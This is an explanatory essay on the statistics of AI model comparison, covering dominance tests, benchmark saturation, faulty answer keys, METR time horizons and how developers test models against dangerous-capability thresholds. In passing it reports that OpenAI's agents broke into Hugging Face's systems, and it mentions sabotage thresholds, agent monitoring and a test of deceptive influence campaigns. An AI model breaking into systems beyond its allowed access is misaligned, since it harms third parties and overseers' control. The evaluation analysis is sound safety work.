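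First-order dominance compares sorted scores and ignores which question each came from, so despite its name, it does not require one model to beat the other on every question. If A scores 9 on a poem and 5 on a proof, and B scores 4 on the poem and 8 on the proof, then A dominates (5 and 9 against 4 and 8) although B scores higher on the proof.

Stochastic dominance also adds nothing when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A distribution of zeros and ones depends only on the share of ones, so the model with the higher score dominates under both kinds of dominance. The method is useful for graded qualities such as helpfulness, toxicity or partial credit.

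#### Testing for dominance

Exact dominance is nearly impossible to establish from a sample, because it must hold at every quantile and the extreme ones are very noisy. Nitsure and colleagues therefore use a *violation ratio*. For the first order, it is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_B(t) - Q_A(t),\,0\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_A(t) - Q_B(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. The tester claims that A almost dominates B if the ratio is significantly below a chosen threshold, using a bootstrap standard error. For C against D, the squared gaps are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and D is ahead in the last three, so the ratio is 3/12, or 0.25.

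Nitsure and colleagues rank many models without choosing a threshold by averaging each model's violation ratio against all the others and comparing the averages. With only two models, this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. By that rule, C beats D in the first order with a ratio of 0.25, even though D scores higher in three of the four columns. D's one bad answer outweighs its three slightly better ones because the formula squares the gaps. That may suit a risk-averse user, but "dominates" is a strong term for this result.

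Their main experiment, on models that are now long out of date, combined eight automatic metrics into one number for each of about 5,000 answers. Ranking the models by how often each beat the others, a common method, put Flan-T5 sixth. The tests of stochastic dominance put it close to last because its worst answers were very poor. Counting wins misses failures of this kind, whatever the age of the models, because it gives a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same weight.

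#### Several qualities at once

Combining the metrics into one number discards information about which qualities occur together. Suppose half of one model's answers are both helpful and polite and the other half are neither, while half of another model's answers are only helpful and the other half are only polite. Each model is helpful half the time and polite half the time, so separate comparisons show no difference, even though a user might strongly prefer one.

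*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) keeps the metrics separate. It defines A as dominating B if the two models' answers can be paired so that, in every pair, A's answer is at least as good as B's on every metric. Neither model in the politeness example dominates the other, because an answer with only one quality is not as good as an answer with both, and an answer with neither is worse than an answer with one.

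Finding the best matching is a problem in *optimal transport*, which studies how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here a match adds a penalty only when B's answer is better on some metric, so the total is zero if A dominates. Dividing this total by the penalty for differences in either direction gives a violation ratio as before.

Estimating a transport cost can take a lot of data, because with $n$ answers and $d$ metrics the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it with eight metrics could take $2^8$, or 256, times as many answers. Rioux and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty that smooths the matching. The smoothed ratio is faster to compute and its error shrinks at a more normal rate, and they prove that the bootstrap gives valid error bars for it. However, it is a slightly different quantity from the original ratio, and it depends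 on the strength of the smoothing as well as on the threshold.

### One underlying ability

If a single general ability determined the scores on all benchmarks, most of the difficulty of proving strict dominance would disappear. In a *single-factor model*, the true score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$ is

$$s_{ik} = a_k + b_k\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $a_k$ reflects how easy the benchmark is, and $b_k$ is a positive number for how strongly its scores respond to ability. A model with higher ability is then better on every benchmark. The test of the average would be enough to prove strict dominance, and A would pass it with a p-value of 0.001.

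Some composite indices rest on a model of this type. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, estimates one ability for each AI model from whatever benchmarks are available. Unlike a plain average, this allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But such an index can't be evidence of strict dominance, because it assumes that the more able model is better on every benchmark.

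Benchmark data can show how closely the assumption holds. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They used *principal component analysis*, in which the first component is the single combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. For the models as released, this component explained 69% of the variation and tracked the computing power used in training.

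When they then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the share rose to 85%, and to 93% among Qwen models. They suspect that much of the remaining variation between released models reflects how well each developer had prepared its model for particular kinds of task.

The rankings also became more alike. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.51 for released models and 0.74 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 25% of pairs differently before the training and about 13% after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.56 for released models.

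A first component of 69% sounds like a lot, but it leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Suppose that it accounts for 69% of the variation on every benchmark, that the rest is specific to each benchmark and normally distributed, and that A's general ability is one standard deviation above B's. A is then better on any given benchmark with probability 85%, and on all five benchmarks of a suite with probability 46%. If the component accounts for 85% of the variation, the probability for all five rises to 79%. (Part of the unexplained variation is measurement error, which makes these figures somewhat too low.)

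Rival models from leading developers are probably much less than a standard deviation apart on this scale. The 61 models ranged from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, or smaller models, to models a hundred times as large, and a wide range of ability makes the general factor look stronger. Specific strengths and weaknesses matter more between two models of similar ability, and those are the comparisons in which developers most want to claim a win on every benchmark.

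A buyer will use the model as it comes, so the figures for released models are the relevant ones. The figures after extra training are better evidence of what a model could do once somebody has adapted it to a task.

A Bayesian analysis could still use a general factor by building into its prior the assumption that a model that leads on some benchmarks tends to lead on others. The conclusion about agent tasks would then depend partly on the 100 tasks and partly on how strongly the analyst believed in the factor.

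### The claims compared

Each row of the table gives one claim, the assumption it needs beyond valid tests on the individual benchmarks, and the result for A against B.

| Claim | Further assumption | Verdict on the example suite |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance | None | Not established (p = 0.34) |
| Dominance within two points | Margins fixed beforehand | Not established (p = 0.15, from agent tasks) |
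| Probably no worse than two points anywhere | All leads equally likely beforehand, and independent | 84% probability |
| Higher average | Weights fixed beforehand, and points worth the same on every benchmark | Established with equal weights (p = 0.001) |
| Wins on most benchmarks of this kind | Benchmarks drawn at random and independently | p = 0.03, but nobody drew them at random |
| First- or second-order stochastic dominance | Graded scores | Adds nothing, since answers are right or wrong |
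| Higher general ability, and so better everywhere | One factor determines all true scores | p = 0.001, but the assumption is false for released models |

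## Ceilings and faulty items

A benchmark can show that model A is better than model B only if A has room to score higher. Researchers use *ceiling* for three ways that room runs out. A benchmark is *saturated* when models make so few mistakes that hardly any items still distinguish them. It has *faulty items* when some answer keys are wrong or some tasks are broken, so that even a perfect model scores below 100%. A suite may also lack tasks hard enough to show where a model's ability ends, so it gives a lower limit for that ability but no useful upper limit.

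Benchmarks now saturate quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026), notes that models score above 90% on MMLU and presents Humanity's Last Exam as a harder test. Artificial Analysis already lists that exam as a "legacy" evaluation, along with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

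### Too few mistakes left

Suppose A's true score is 98%, B's is 96%, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of the items. By the earlier formula, a test needs about 770 items to have 80% power to show that A is better. GPQA Diamond has 198. On a test of that size, exactly one model would be right on about ten items. A would have to be the one that is right on at least nine of them, which would happen only about 15% of the time.

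Even a perfect model can fail to win significantly if the benchmark is too short. If A never makes a mistake, it wins every item that B misses. Five wins out of five are enough for significance, so the benchmark only has to be long enough for B to miss at least five items.

| B's true score | Items needed for an 80% chance of showing that a perfect model is better |
|---|---|
| 96% | 170 |
| 98% | 340 |
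| 99% | 670 |
| 99.5% | 1,340 |

If B misses four items or fewer, no result can show that A is better, because even four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.06. On a benchmark of 198 questions, a score of 98% means B missed only four. A suite that includes such a benchmark cannot support a claim of strict dominance, even if A leads by 35 points on all the others.

### Margins near the maximum score

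Saturation makes non-inferiority too easy to show. If the old model scores 99%, a margin of two percentage points allows the new one to score just above 97%, with nearly three times as many mistakes. If the old model scores 60%, the same margin allows only 5% more mistakes.

One alternative is to set the margin as a ratio of error rates, for example by requiring that the new model make less than 1.5 times as many mistakes as the old one. Another is to use the *odds*, the number of right answers for each wrong one, and require that they not fall by more than a third. The table shows the lowest score each rule allows.

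| Old model's score | Two-point margin | 1.5 times the errors | Odds reduced by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% | 85% | 85.7% |
| 97% | 95% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The two ratio rules are most useful for scores above 90%, where they nearly agree. Neither makes much sense at 60%, where one would allow a loss of 20 points and the other a loss of 10. A tester could sensibly require the new model to meet both a two-point margin and an error ratio. The margin would then be the stricter requirement at low scores, and the ratio at high ones.

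To test an error ratio of 1.5 with paired data, the tester gives each item a value of 1.5 if only the old model is wrong, −1 if only the new model is wrong, 0.5 if both are wrong and 0 if neither is wrong. The new model passes if the lower bound on the average value is above zero.

On the knowledge benchmark in the example suite, A gets 80 items wrong and B gets 90, including 40 that both get wrong. If B is a cheaper replacement for A, the average value is 0.015 with a standard error of 0.006, so B passes, though it would fail with a ratio of 1.25.

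The stricter rule requires many more items. For two equal models that score 99% and share half of their mistakes, 80% power requires about 155 items with a two-point margin and about 4,300 with an error ratio of 1.5. The points margin requires fewer items only because it does not distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of nearly 3%.

### What faulty items do to a score

Let $e$ be the share of faulty items, $s$ a model's score on the sound ones, and $g$ the share of faulty items on which the model happens to satisfy the faulty key or test. The score on the whole benchmark is then

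$$(1-e)\,s + e\,g$$

and A's lead over B is

$$(1-e)(s_A - s_B) + e\,(g_A - g_B).$$

If 6.5% of the items are faulty and no model is marked correct on them, the highest possible score is 93.5%. If model A scores 98% on the sound items and model B scores 96%, their overall scores are 91.6% and 89.8%. A's lead shrinks only slightly, from 2 points to 1.9. But A appears to fail on 8.4% of the items, and more than three-quarters of those failures are due to faults in the benchmark.

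An error ratio is badly distorted in this case. B really makes twice as many mistakes as A, but its reported error rate is only 1.2 times as high, so on a long enough benchmark B would pass a test that allows a ratio of up to 1.5.

Faulty items also add noise if the models' answers sometimes match the incorrect answer keys. Suppose exactly one of the two models is marked correct on 40% of the faulty items, with neither model favored. The overall discordance rate then rises from 5% to 7.3%, and the number of items needed to show that A is better rises from 770 to about 1,280.

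The last term in the formula for the lead can distort the result more. If B matches the faulty answer keys 29 percentage points more often than A, A's real two-point lead disappears from the scores. This could happen if B had memorised the published answers, including the errors, while A worked out each problem.

#### Audits

Faulty items in GSM8K hid a difference between two models. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT reviewed the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, removed 110 that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to ten more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the original benchmark. On the cleaned version, Claude made two and Llama made 17.

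So about 43 of Claude's 45 apparent errors came from bad problems, against 28 of Llama's. Llama had agreed with the flawed answer key more often, by just enough to hide its extra mistakes. A paired test on the cleaned version gives a p-value below 0.001, where the original showed a tie. (Not all of Claude's 43 answers were right, since an ambiguous problem may have no single right answer.)

Other audits have found similar or higher fault rates. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), re-annotated 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark has errors. In virology, the share was 57%. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

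In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every other task is sound. The 59% is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark, because tasks that models often fail are the most likely to be broken.

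#### Eight models with equally poor scores

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "ceiling" in yet another sense, for a cluster of poor scores rather than scores close to the maximum. The researchers had 47 people put 62 open-ended questions to ten models and rate how faithfully each response matched a reference answer written by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash deviated from the references by 47% and 49% on average. The other eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, deviated by 78 to 81%, and the researchers call this band a ceiling.

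The study tested the eight models for equivalence instead of relying on non-significant differences. All 28 pairs were equivalent within five points, and 24 were equivalent within three. But the researchers also call the models "statistically indistinguishable", based on tests that ignored the fact that the models answered the same 62 questions. The models' results on those questions had correlations of at least 0.85, so Llama's lead of nearly three points over ChatGPT is probably about five standard errors. A paired test would very likely find that the lead is significant but smaller than the five-point margin.

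The equivalence holds for how closely the models' answers match these particular reference answers, and it may not extend to correctness. Each question had only one reference answer, so a correct response that took a different approach could get a low rating, much as a right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. On average, raters placed the eight models between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful", which is hard to believe as a judgment of whether GPT-5.2 answers questions correctly. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure correctness, and that a five-point scale may compress differences near its ends.

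### When the hardest tasks are too easy

The best-known example of a suite with too few hard tasks is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

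If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon (the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%) lies beyond them, and analysts have to extrapolate. For example, if a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks, the usual logistic curve through those two points puts the horizon at 25 hours. The horizon would be 16 hours if the second figure were 50%, and 49 hours if it were 70%. With 31 tasks in the longest group, the standard error of that group's success rate is about nine percentage points, so all three horizons are plausible.

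METR's published intervals follow this pattern. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is less than half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this spread to near-saturation. There are also few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often guesses.

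*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR results on harder tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress.

The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because important work often has no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task on which every model scores zero is no better for ranking them than one that every model completes.

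#### Uncertainty that the intervals leave out

The intervals mainly reflect the small number of tasks. In its March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and says intervals of a factor of two in each direction are common. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. Failures on those tasks flatten the curve, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon, so a few broken easy tasks could make a model look *more* capable.

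The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error in the human times shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction and largely cancels when models are compared, as item difficulty does in a paired test.

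A ratio of two horizons is still hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A margin such as "no more than 20% shorter" would mean different things at different horizon lengths.

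A missing upper limit on A's ability does little harm to a claim that A beats B, which only requires A's horizon to be reliably longer than B's. A missing limit matters much more when the claim is that a model cannot do something, as in tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Repairing or replacing a benchmark

Cleaning a benchmark takes expert time, but comparing two models doesn't require a full audit. If both models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question, correcting the key changes both scores equally. Only questions they answered differently can change the lead. On the example suite's science benchmark, that is at most 24 of the 198 questions. Auditors must check all of these without knowing which model gave which answer. A developer that reviewed only its own model's failures would find only corrections that favor its model.

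Adding harder items reduces saturation, but they are expensive and soon become saturated too. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This noticeably narrowed the intervals for recent models, but in its February 2026 progress report METR described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost a million dollars.

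Selecting the hardest items from an existing benchmark takes less work but leaves fewer items. For example, Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of CritPt v2 that has 40 problems. With one run per problem for each model and a discordance rate of 20%, A would need to lead by nearly 12 points on this subset to be significantly better. The firm runs each problem five times, but that reduces only the noise from variation between runs.

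#### Reliability scores

Another option is to keep the easy items and require consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four close variants, such as a request to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on single attempts. On a stricter score, which credits only consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the same five ranged from 80.5 to 92.4%.

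Counting an item as correct only if every attempt is right spreads out the scores and makes the models look easier to tell apart, but it may add no statistical power. Suppose A is right 98% of the time on every item, B is right 96% of the time, and each attempts every item four times. Averaging the attempts gives A a lead of 2 points. Strict scoring gives it a lead of 7.3 points, but the noise grows by about the same factor. For 80% power, averaging needs about 225 items and strict scoring about 230.

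If each model always fails the same few items, the strict score doesn't widen the gap between models. Real models fail some items every time and others only sometimes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The argument for reliability scores has to be that they measure something users need. Someone automating a workflow cares whether a model succeeds every time, and a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only 82% of the time.

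Strict scores are also more vulnerable to faulty items. If a model had to get all four prompts in a family right and 2% of prompts were faulty at random, about 8% of families would be impossible to pass. METR cites the risk of broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time.

The ranking on Humanity's First Exam also needs some care. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam may test the weaknesses of Google's and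 Anthropic's models slightly more than those of OpenAI's. 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so the exam mostly separates models by how well they read images.

#### Excluding saturated benchmarks

The easiest remedy is to leave saturated benchmarks out of the superiority claim. Before testing its new model, a developer could decide to exclude any benchmark where the rival makes too few mistakes for a test to detect a plausible lead. Because this rule doesn't depend on the new model's results, it avoids the bias of dropping benchmarks after seeing who won.

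The rule should use scores from an earlier test of the rival on different items. If the rule uses the rival's score in the comparison itself, it will tend to drop benchmarks where the rival was lucky and keep those where the rival was unlucky, which favors the new model.

Excluding saturated benchmarks also narrows the claim to "better on every benchmark that was not saturated", and it could hide a real decline on the benchmarks left out. A developer can guard against this by still requiring the new model to be non-inferior on them, with the margin set as a ratio of the two models' error rates. If a benchmark has too few items for that test, the developer can report only that the result is inconclusive.

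## Showing that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. On these tests, the developer wants a low score, to show that the model lacks the ability. Most of the tests compare the model with a fixed level of ability rather than with another model.

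### Thresholds in words, lines in numbers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of the policies describe *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that would pose severe risks and need new safeguards, and compare test results with these thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. Each threshold requires safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and protection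 against theft of the model.

All four definitions are mostly in words rather than numbers. The fourth comes closest to a numerical threshold. A doubling in the rate of AI progress can count as crossing it, but only if automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

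OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. Automated tests serve as proxies for the written definitions of these levels, and each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance. A group of company leaders then weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

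Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on critical capability levels. Version 2.0, from 2025, planned "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold to flag that a model may be close to a critical level. Setting the alert below the critical level leaves a buffer, which matters because models improve between tests. If a dangerous ability grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, a developer who tested every six months would need to set the alert at about a third of the dangerous level. Anthropic once had a fixed sixfold buffer, but dropped it in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

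The *threshold* is a level of ability described in words, and the *line* is the test score used to represent it. A low score shows that a model is below the threshold only if the model's true score is below the line and a model below the line is also below the threshold. Statistical tests can help only with the first condition.

### Presuming safety or presuming danger

Let $\theta$ be the model's true score on a test and $L$ the line. The tester can start from either of two null hypotheses.

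| Presumption | Null hypothesis | Evidence needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $\theta \le L$ | Lower bound above the line |
| Danger | $\theta \ge L$ | Upper bound below the line |

Presuming danger gives a test of the same form as non-inferiority, with a fixed line in place of the comparator less the margin. The choice makes the most difference when there is little data. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts at some kind of task, and the tester makes eight attempts, all of which fail. The upper bound is the success rate at which eight failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

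$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%.$$

So eight failures out of eight are compatible with a success rate three times the threshold. The table shows what the tester could conclude from tests of different sizes.

| Attempts | Shown to be below 10% | Undecided | Shown to be above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Never | 0 to 2 successes | 3 or more |
| 30 | 0 successes | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
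| 100 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

A model with a result in the "undecided" column passes if the tester presumes it is safe, but not if the tester presumes it is dangerous. With eight attempts and a presumption of safety, a model passes if it succeeds at most twice, so one that succeeds 30% of the time would pass 55% of the time. If the tester presumes danger, no model could pass with only eight attempts.

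Comparing the reported score with the threshold, without any bound, falls between the two. A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold then passes about half the time.

#### How many failures are enough

When no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. It takes 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5%, 299 to bring it below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. In a small test, a single success raises the bound substantially, from 31% to 47% with eight attempts.

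A test with just enough attempts to clear a model that never succeeds will fail many safe models. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, 29 attempts without a success are enough to clear a model. But a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 29 attempts about a quarter of the time, and so fail the test. If the tester makes 46 attempts and allows one success, the upper bound on the success rate is still below 10%, and the same model passes 92% of the time.

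These figures apply when attempts are independent. Eight attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks of the same kind, so bounding the general ability requires testing the model on many different tasks.

#### The argument for presuming danger

The argument has four premises.

1. A tester can make two mistakes, clearing a dangerous model or flagging a safe one.
2. A significance test at the 5% level limits only the mistake of wrongly rejecting its null hypothesis. The chance of the other mistake depends on how much data there is.
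3. The developer usually decides how much data to collect, and gains if the model passes.
4. Clearing a dangerous model is much the worse mistake.

If all four hold, the null hypothesis should be that the model is dangerous. The 5% limit then applies to the worse mistake, which is declaring a dangerous model safe. A developer who wants the model to pass also has a reason to test it more, whereas they would have a reason to test it less if the null hypothesis were that the model is safe.

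The first two premises are hard to dispute, and outside testers can weaken the third. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because false alarms also do harm. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of that harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These burdens came partly from a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also warned users that its extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including computer security work, so a false alarm can itself reduce security.

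A simple rule weighs the two mistakes. If clearing a dangerous model is $R$ times as bad as flagging a safe one, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the probability of danger, given all the evidence, is above

$$\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

With $R = 19$ this is 5%, and with $R = 999$ it is 0.1%. OpenAI's framework concerns harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a ratio in the thousands may be reasonable for a model that could cause them, and the usual 5% would then be too lenient.

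The rule also addresses the common worry that presuming danger would require huge tests of models nobody suspects. Unlike a p-value, the probability in the rule can draw on evidence from outside the test. For example, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model it has already judged to be below the High level.

The case for presuming safety is stronger when the line is much easier to reach than the threshold. A model can then score above the line without being dangerous, and if the best models all do so, the developer can no longer use an alarm to identify which of them need more protection. Presuming danger also means that a developer with only small or saturated tests can never clear a capable model. That is a reason to build better tests, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide on a release this month.

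#### What developers do

OpenAI's framework leans towards presuming safety. If no automated test result reaches its indicative threshold, the company's advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. But OpenAI presumed danger in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model's actions wherever it worked as an agent.

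OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws. It also had experts work with the model on well-protected software, where the model found unknown flaws and built working attacks. A few successes like these are enough to show that a model can do something, but a few failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because they are consistent with a wide range of success rates.

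By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which puts the burden of proof on them. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic's policy moved in that direction in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3.4 of the policy has no general rule for doubtful cases, although the sabotage threshold applies if a model could *plausibly* carry out sabotage. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the first weapons threshold, and treats Opus 5 as if it does. This caution takes relatively little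 extra work because the company already has the safeguards in place.

### Several tests at once

Developers usually run several tests for one threshold. The need for a correction depends on how the results combine and on the presumption.

If a score above the line on *any* test counts as crossing the threshold, the developer must show that the model is below the line on every test to clear it. This is an intersection-union claim, like strict dominance, so each upper bound can stay at 95% without a correction for multiple testing. It also loses power in the same way, so a developer who uses many tests will often fail to clear a model that is below the line on all of them.

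A developer who presumes safety has the opposite problem, because false alarms accumulate across tests. Each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a model exactly at the threshold on ten independent tests would set off at least one about 40% of the time. A model far below the thresholds would set off far fewer.

The Bonferroni correction would bring that 40% down to at most 5%, but it would make each test much less sensitive. In the example with eight attempts and a 10% threshold, an alarm would require five successes instead of three. A model with a true success rate of 30% would then set off the alarm on that test only 6% of the time, compared with 45% without the correction. Adding more tests would reduce the sensitivity of each one further, which is a strange property for a safety check.

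The logic reverses if a model is dangerous only when it can do *every* step of some process. Showing that it fails at one step is then enough to clear it. A developer who tests five steps and relies on the lowest result has five chances to clear the model by luck, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, a model exactly at the threshold on all five steps would be cleared 23% of the time if the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level.

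### Opus 5 against fixed lines

The Opus 5 card gives examples of fixed cutoffs. Anthropic used automated tests for the first weapons threshold and called the tests' cutoffs "benchmarks of notable capability".

| Test | Opus 5 | Line |
|---|---|---|
| First long task | 0.802 | Above 0.80 |
| Second long task | 0.872 | Above 0.80 |
| Questions with images | 0.59 | 0.221, the average score of experts |
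| Ten targets | 7 successes | 10 successes |

The first score, 0.802, is just over the line of 0.8. A score of 0.798 would have been practically the same evidence, but it would have been under the line. If the standard error were 0.03, a score would have to be below about 0.75 to show that the model was under the line, and above about 0.85 to show that it was over. The second score would then be clearly over, and the first would be undecided.

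In the last row, a model must succeed on every target to reach even the threshold for low concern. If the targets were independent, a model that succeeded on each one 90% of the time would reach that threshold only 35% of the time. Setting the threshold at the maximum score therefore favors clearing the model, because one unlucky failure is enough to keep it below.

Crossing three of the four lines changed little, since Anthropic was already treating Opus 5 as past this threshold. The lines for the second weapons threshold mattered more. On one test, Anthropic compared the model's average over eight attempts with the results of 57 people. Opus 5 was above their 75th percentile on both scores, which was the first of two lines. It also passed the line on a second test.

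Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was below the second threshold, partly because the card describes success on these tests as "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability. A bad result on such a test can rule out the ability, but the developer needs other evidence to determine whether a model that does well is dangerous. For Opus 5, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5, a model it had already assessed.

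A threshold based on human scores is itself an uncertain estimate. With 57 people, the 95% confidence interval for the population's 75th percentile runs from roughly the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score.

#### The highest score from several snapshots

Anthropic tested several *snapshots* (versions of the model saved during training), including one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. For each test, it reported the highest score of any snapshot as an estimate of the most the model could do.

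The highest of several scores can work well as an upper bound. Suppose five snapshots are equally able and the errors in their scores are independent and symmetric. As with a sweep by one of two equal models, the chance that all five scores fall below the true score is 3%, so the highest is a 97% upper bound. But snapshots tested on the same items tend to have correlated errors. If the correlation between any two errors is one half, that chance rises to 17%. The bound is even less reliable if the early snapshots were less able than the final model, because they are then unlikely to have the highest score. An upper bound for the final model alone is easier to interpret.

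### Fable 5.1 and a saturated test

In September 2026, a test of Fable 5.1 gave a result in the range for a threshold on running deceptive influence campaigns, and Anthropic classified the outcome as inconclusive. The threshold came from a separate framework that the company uses to comply with regulations. To reach Tier 2, a model must run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time.

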